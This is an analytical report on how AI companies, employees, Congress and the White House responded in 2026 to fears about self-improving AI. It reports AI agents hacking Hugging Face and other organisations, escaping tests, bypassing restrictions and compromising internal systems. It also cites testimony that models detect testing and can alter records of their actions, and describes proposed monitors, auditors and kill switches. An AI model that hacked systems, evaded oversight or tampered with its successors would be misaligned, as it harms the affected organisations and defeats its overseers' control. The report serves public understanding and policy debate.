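Amodei has since made promises that sound stronger. Wright reports that after Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei wrote that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. In his second essay, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Outsiders could check a promise to stop after a particular test result, but not one that depends on what Amodei believes.

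Even so, the delay announced on 30 November is more than the February policy seems to require. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Could one company simply stop?

Executives usually reply that if a careful company stopped, a less careful one would take the lead. Geoffrey Irving, who wants the companies to slow down without waiting for one another, thinks the executives exaggerate this problem. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'," he told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

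The disagreement depends on how rivals would behave. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and a careless one has a 40% chance. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when the careful company wins and 20% when the careless one does, the overall risk is 14%. If the careful company stops and its rival carries on as before, the risk rises to 20%. But a rival with nobody close behind might take more time over safety. If that cut its risk below 14%, the careful company would have reduced the overall risk by stopping.

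The executives therefore assume that their rivals are much less careful, and that this would not change much if the pressure eased. They also assume that they can judge their rivals fairly, and Zarkesh doubted that his former colleagues at Anthropic could. Irving's argument holds only if part of the danger comes from the race itself, or if a company can slow down a lot before losing the lead.

Recent events give each side some support. Google's releases show that a rival will not necessarily wait, though they do not show that Google is less careful. Anthropic delayed its next model without an agreement, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A long halt would be a much harder test, and the rise in shares could have other explanations.

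Amodei's figures suggest how long a company could delay by itself. If leading American laboratories are a few months apart, one with a three-month lead could delay for six weeks and still be ahead, but it could not stop for a year without losing that lead. He also believes that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even if all the American laboratories slowed down together, they could lose their lead within a year.

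A company that lost first place would still have influence. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that its rivals have to copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that a company in second place can also do this, though less effectively, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei has reasons for continuing besides rivals. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. An agreement that included China would address only the first reason. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, because if he would not, coordination is not the real obstacle.

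### Did employees cause any of this?

Three of the four interruptions to training followed incidents. OpenAI paused training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after an agent bypassed its restrictions. Anthropic's August pauses came soon after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. In the fourth case, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Employees ran those tests and investigated those incidents, but that is different from persuading a company to change course by warning the public.

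The promise to admit embedded evaluators is a more plausible case, because Amodei made it four days after Coxon resigned. Alberto thinks the resignation had made the public more receptive. But in June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for a law requiring developers to engage independent evaluators. Altman also said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published his essay, but probably did not give him the idea.

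Coxon was not the only person to leave. According to Singh, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, which would mean he was already a former employee when he publicly supported Coxon's account. Benton said companies were "underinvesting in safety", and he planned to evaluate AI independently. Two departures from a company with thousands of employees would hardly slow its work, but executives might fear that more would follow.

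*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, had a clearer effect. Amodei used its title for his own essay and linked to its website. But he had signed the letter, and OpenAI had helped with the wording, so it is hard to say whether the staff persuaded their leaders or the leaders already agreed with them. The same uncertainty applies to Pachocki, an employee who issued a warning and later obtained his chief executive's support for a limit, because he also helps decide what OpenAI builds.

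Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay to Anthropic's next model, so staff pressure is a possible explanation. Axios reported the fears of Anthropic and OpenAI employees six days before his announcement, but Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay in the company's reply to Axios. If that was the same delay, as seems likely, the article cannot have caused it. The same employees might have raised their concerns inside the company much earlier, but neither Amodei nor the anonymous sources are known to have said that this led to the decision.

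In 2024, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel former employees' vested equity after some of them objected to its departure agreements. This is the case where employees' influence is easiest to trace. The change made it easier to warn the public but did not slow AI development.

Staff may also influence laboratories when they choose where to work. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He names no example, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. But if Amodei is right, researchers might change a laboratory more by turning down a job there and explaining why than by resigning from it.

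## How have governments and the public responded?

Governments, unlike employees, can impose the same limits on every laboratory at once. By early December 2026, the US federal government had not done so. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, then signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. Members of Congress questioned the companies and heard from former employees, but had not agreed on a law.

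### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress were asking questions before Coxon resigned. In August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had until that date to answer the questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Leaving such instructions would be an early form of the last step in the feared sequence, in which a system tampers with its successors.

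The House Democrats also wanted chief executives to testify under oath, but as the minority party they could not arrange this without the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

The Trump administration had already restricted some model releases that summer. On 4 August it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about how it regulated frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

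Coxon's resignation on 8 September increased the pressure on Congress. By the next day, critics were accusing lawmakers of ignoring the insiders, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026). On 11 September, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators had separately demanded information from OpenAI about the July attack on Hugging Face. Congress could investigate that attack much more easily than Coxon's predictions.

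### Trump calls the danger a hoax

Amodei's essay of 12 September asked for government help in slowing AI development, and Trump rejected the idea within two days. In Ireland on Sunday, he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (reproduced in TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The summer's restrictions on new models give that claim some support, but they covered releases, not research inside the laboratories.

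In another post that day, Trump called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

Vice President JD Vance was suspicious for a different reason. He said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", which The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes to mean that large firms want an advantage over their competitors. Rules that bankrupted the companies would be unlikely to give them that advantage. By contrast, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, argued in a Fortune opinion piece, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026),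 that Congress should listen to the builders before it was too late.

Speaker Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". This is a serious argument against slowing only American laboratories. It applies less to the employees' July letter, which asked the government to support an international effort.

Trump may also have been reacting to Amodei himself. TheWrap traces Trump's hostility toward him to a dispute over military use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic would not lift its safety restrictions for the Department of Defense, and Trump responded by telling federal agencies to wind down their use of the products.

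### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch. That morning he had promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). After the lunch, he announced the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

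Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

1. Technical controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
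3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

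The clause on hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents. Self-improvement, the main subject of the insiders' warnings, does not appear in any of the four layers. A company that monitored its models carefully could comply while automating its research as fast as it liked. The auditors also report to the board, so the public and the government might never learn what they find.

The second layer works only if executives listen to their staff. On the day of the signing, while Altman was giving a speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to those failures.

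The signatories and their allies disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump was not serious about the risks. The accord suggests that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

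### Former employees testify

The next day, Daniel Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. In his opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed there was about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. People now manage AI agents much as they would employees. After full automation, he said, they would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI's own explanations to know what was going on.

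Like other insiders, he said that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that their written reasoning is becoming less informative. He added that models are getting good enough at hacking to alter the records of what they did, although the idea that a model could hide its misbehaviour for long is still a prediction.

Kokotajlo made two requests, the first for much more transparency. He said several groups of agents had gone rogue at OpenAI, and one had seriously compromised the company's internal systems. Yet he said OpenAI let METR investigate only one incident and spend only six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

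His second request was to move computing power away from automated research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. A company with 100 units of computing power would then cut research from 50 units to 10. But if its total tripled every year, research would be back at 50 units after about 18 months. A lasting slowdown would therefore need a limit on the amount of computing power as well as the share. Officials would need reliable figures from the companies to enforce either limit, so the second request depends on the first.

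Kokotajlo proposed telling real pacing from talk by checking whether progress towards automated research slows at Anthropic and OpenAI. The test is good in principle, but the companies produce most of the measurements themselves, and progress could also slow because the remaining work is harder.

On 5 October, Kokotajlo appeared before the New York City Council with Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner. Coxon came voluntarily, but the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, which it rarely does. It was the first hearing of its kind since 2022 in which all 51 members were invited to take part. The council was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

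Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He had given no probability for his fears when he resigned. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", higher than the 25% he has given for a catastrophe, though the two figures may refer to different outcomes.

Coxon's account of his own work was easier to assess than his forecast. He said that near the end of his time at Anthropic he had been trying to "automate" himself. He added that AI now writes most of the code at these companies "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". This is plausible, since Anthropic has admitted that its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

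Turner added details about his failed attempt to change Google's Pentagon contract, though this had little to do with self-improving AI. He said the contract had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Hassabis had passed Turner's 25 pages of proposals to two senior policy executives, who were still evaluating them when Google signed the contract.

*'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not tell the council how large the worst-case risk was. Their answer is defensible, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate that risk. But it is in tension with Amodei's 2025 statement that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

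A city council has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models, but it can record testimony from former employees. A subpoena may help some of them to speak, because a private contract generally cannot excuse a witness from testifying.

### Congress after the midterms

Several senators responded within a day to Axios's report on worried OpenAI and Anthropic employees. The report came out three weeks after the November election, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting on 3 January 2027. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four of the senators. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to step up, and Bernie Sanders wanted it to pause advanced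 AI development immediately.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the American people "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. From January, his party will be able to subpoena witnesses. But Congress would have to identify the anonymous sources to summon them, and some might lose their jobs as a result. It might learn more by demanding the companies' test records, then asking named employees to explain them in private.

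Congress also has other priorities. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a list kept by *Tech Policy Press*, covers the technology investigations that lawmakers say they plan. Of the six entries dated from 24 November to 1 December, the week after the Axios report, none concerns the safety of unreleased models and four concern Nvidia. Lawmakers wanted to know whether its most advanced chips had reached China.

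The companies' leaders added their own requests on 30 November. Besides the waiting period described earlier, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. Hours later, Altman and Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they argued people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

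The measures closest to becoming law were about China. Lawmakers were trying to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass by the end of the year. The three bills would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months. Amodei and OpenAI supported all three. The bills would not slow American AI development, but they could make a slowdown less risky by holding China back.

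Several other bills were circulating by early December, some with support from both parties. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" that can stop their systems after a breach, and Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

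Any law would probably need Trump's signature, since overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House issued in March. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education in using AI. These topics have little to do with losing control of AI, so a bill built around them might pass without giving the insiders what they want.

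Lawmakers had also not decided whether a federal law should replace state rules. Some states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, for example, already makes developers report critical safety incidents, so laboratories would face less oversight if Congress overrode it with a weaker law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, thinks the growing number of state laws puts pressure on Congress to act. She was more optimistic about a federal law in December than she had been a year earlier.

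### What the public wants

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". By comparison, 34% of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey preferred a slower pace. The two surveys used different questions, though, and the attack on Hugging Face happened between them.

People who think AI is developing too fast may never have heard of self-improvement. They may be worried about their jobs, their children or a data centre that could raise their electricity bills. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that voters hate AI because they fear losing control. That could mean control over their own lives as much as human control over machines. The Associated Press reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise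 keeping AI under human control, which is closer to the researchers' warnings.

Campaigners are trying to turn this unease into political pressure. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. He also expects Republican opposition to regulation to collapse suddenly. So far, though, only some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down.

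People have also protested in person, at the Anthropic demonstration that Coxon joined and at one outside OpenAI's headquarters in November, which is pictured in Wright's article. Neither protest is a good measure of public opinion, because protesters are even less representative than people who sign letters, and many who agree with them live far from San Francisco.

### What insiders asked for and what they got

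Three requests recur in insiders' letters, papers and testimony. The insiders want outsiders to have access to the laboratories, companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, and governments to be able to stop or delay the most dangerous work.

| Request | White House accord | Ideas before Congress in December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with access similar to an employee's | An outside auditor for each company, on unspecified terms | Continuous independent evaluation |
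| Disclosure of research automation | Nothing specific | General transparency rules and incident reports |
| Government power to halt or delay training | None | Amodei's proposals, a company "kill switch" and Sanders' ban |

Insiders have made the most progress on access. The accord at least reflects the principle that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. But Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR already goes further, because METR works inside the company and can publish its findings. Under the accord, an auditor could spend a few days reading documents and then report privately to the board.

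Governments have made much less progress on disclosure. Officials would learn from incident reports when something had gone wrong, but a laboratory could automate nearly all its research without an incident. Officials would then learn about a major change in how AI is made only if the company chose to tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation, but each decides what to measure and could stop publishing at any time.

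The government has no new power to halt training. The kind of kill switch lawmakers have discussed would let a company stop its own system after a breach, but it would not give the government that power. Amodei's proposal would let officials intervene even if the company wanted to continue. The difference would matter most in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to continue.

Governments have mainly adopted the researchers' requests that burden the companies least, partly because the others are harder to write into law. An official with the power to halt training would need to know when to use it, and even the researchers who ask for such a power have not agreed on a threshold.

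### Warnings or incidents?

Incidents and insiders' warnings came so close together that almost every political response followed both. This makes it hard to credit any response to the warnings alone.

| Response | Earlier incident | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' letters, August | Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents | *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July |
| Senators' questions to OpenAI, by 11 September | The attack on Hugging Face | Coxon's resignation, 8 September |
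| White House accord, 29 September | Another OpenAI agent's escape, disclosed days before | Amodei's essay and the paper by Chan and colleagues |
| Senators' demands, 25 November | Internal tests in which models were hard to control | The employees who described those tests to Axios |

The evidence politicians cite is a better guide to what prompted their responses than the dates are. The House letters and the senators' questions were about escaped agents, and the accord includes a clause on hacking, so incidents probably prompted most of these responses. The strongest evidence of the insiders' influence is Kelly's statement in November that "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm", though the employees' fears were partly about what had happened in tests. Politicians also cite evidence that supports what they already wanted. Schatz, for instance, had led the senators who questioned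 OpenAI about safety in 2024.

It would also be hard to tell from a poll which event changed public opinion. Suppose the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast had risen from 54% in June to 64% in September. In between, agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees signed a letter, Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins and Coxon resigned. Any of these could have caused the rise, as could electricity prices. Daily polling would help a little, because a jump on 9 September would suggest that Coxon's resignation was the cause. But many people first heard about the Hugging Face attack through coverage of his resignation, so the attack would still account for part of the jump.

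An experiment could better separate the effects of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning on public opinion. Researchers could randomly assign 2,000 people to four groups, show them an account of the attack, the warning, both or neither, and then ask whether AI is developing too fast. With 500 people in each group, they could not be confident about differences smaller than about six percentage points. They would also need people who had not already made up their minds, who are harder to find now than they would have been in June.
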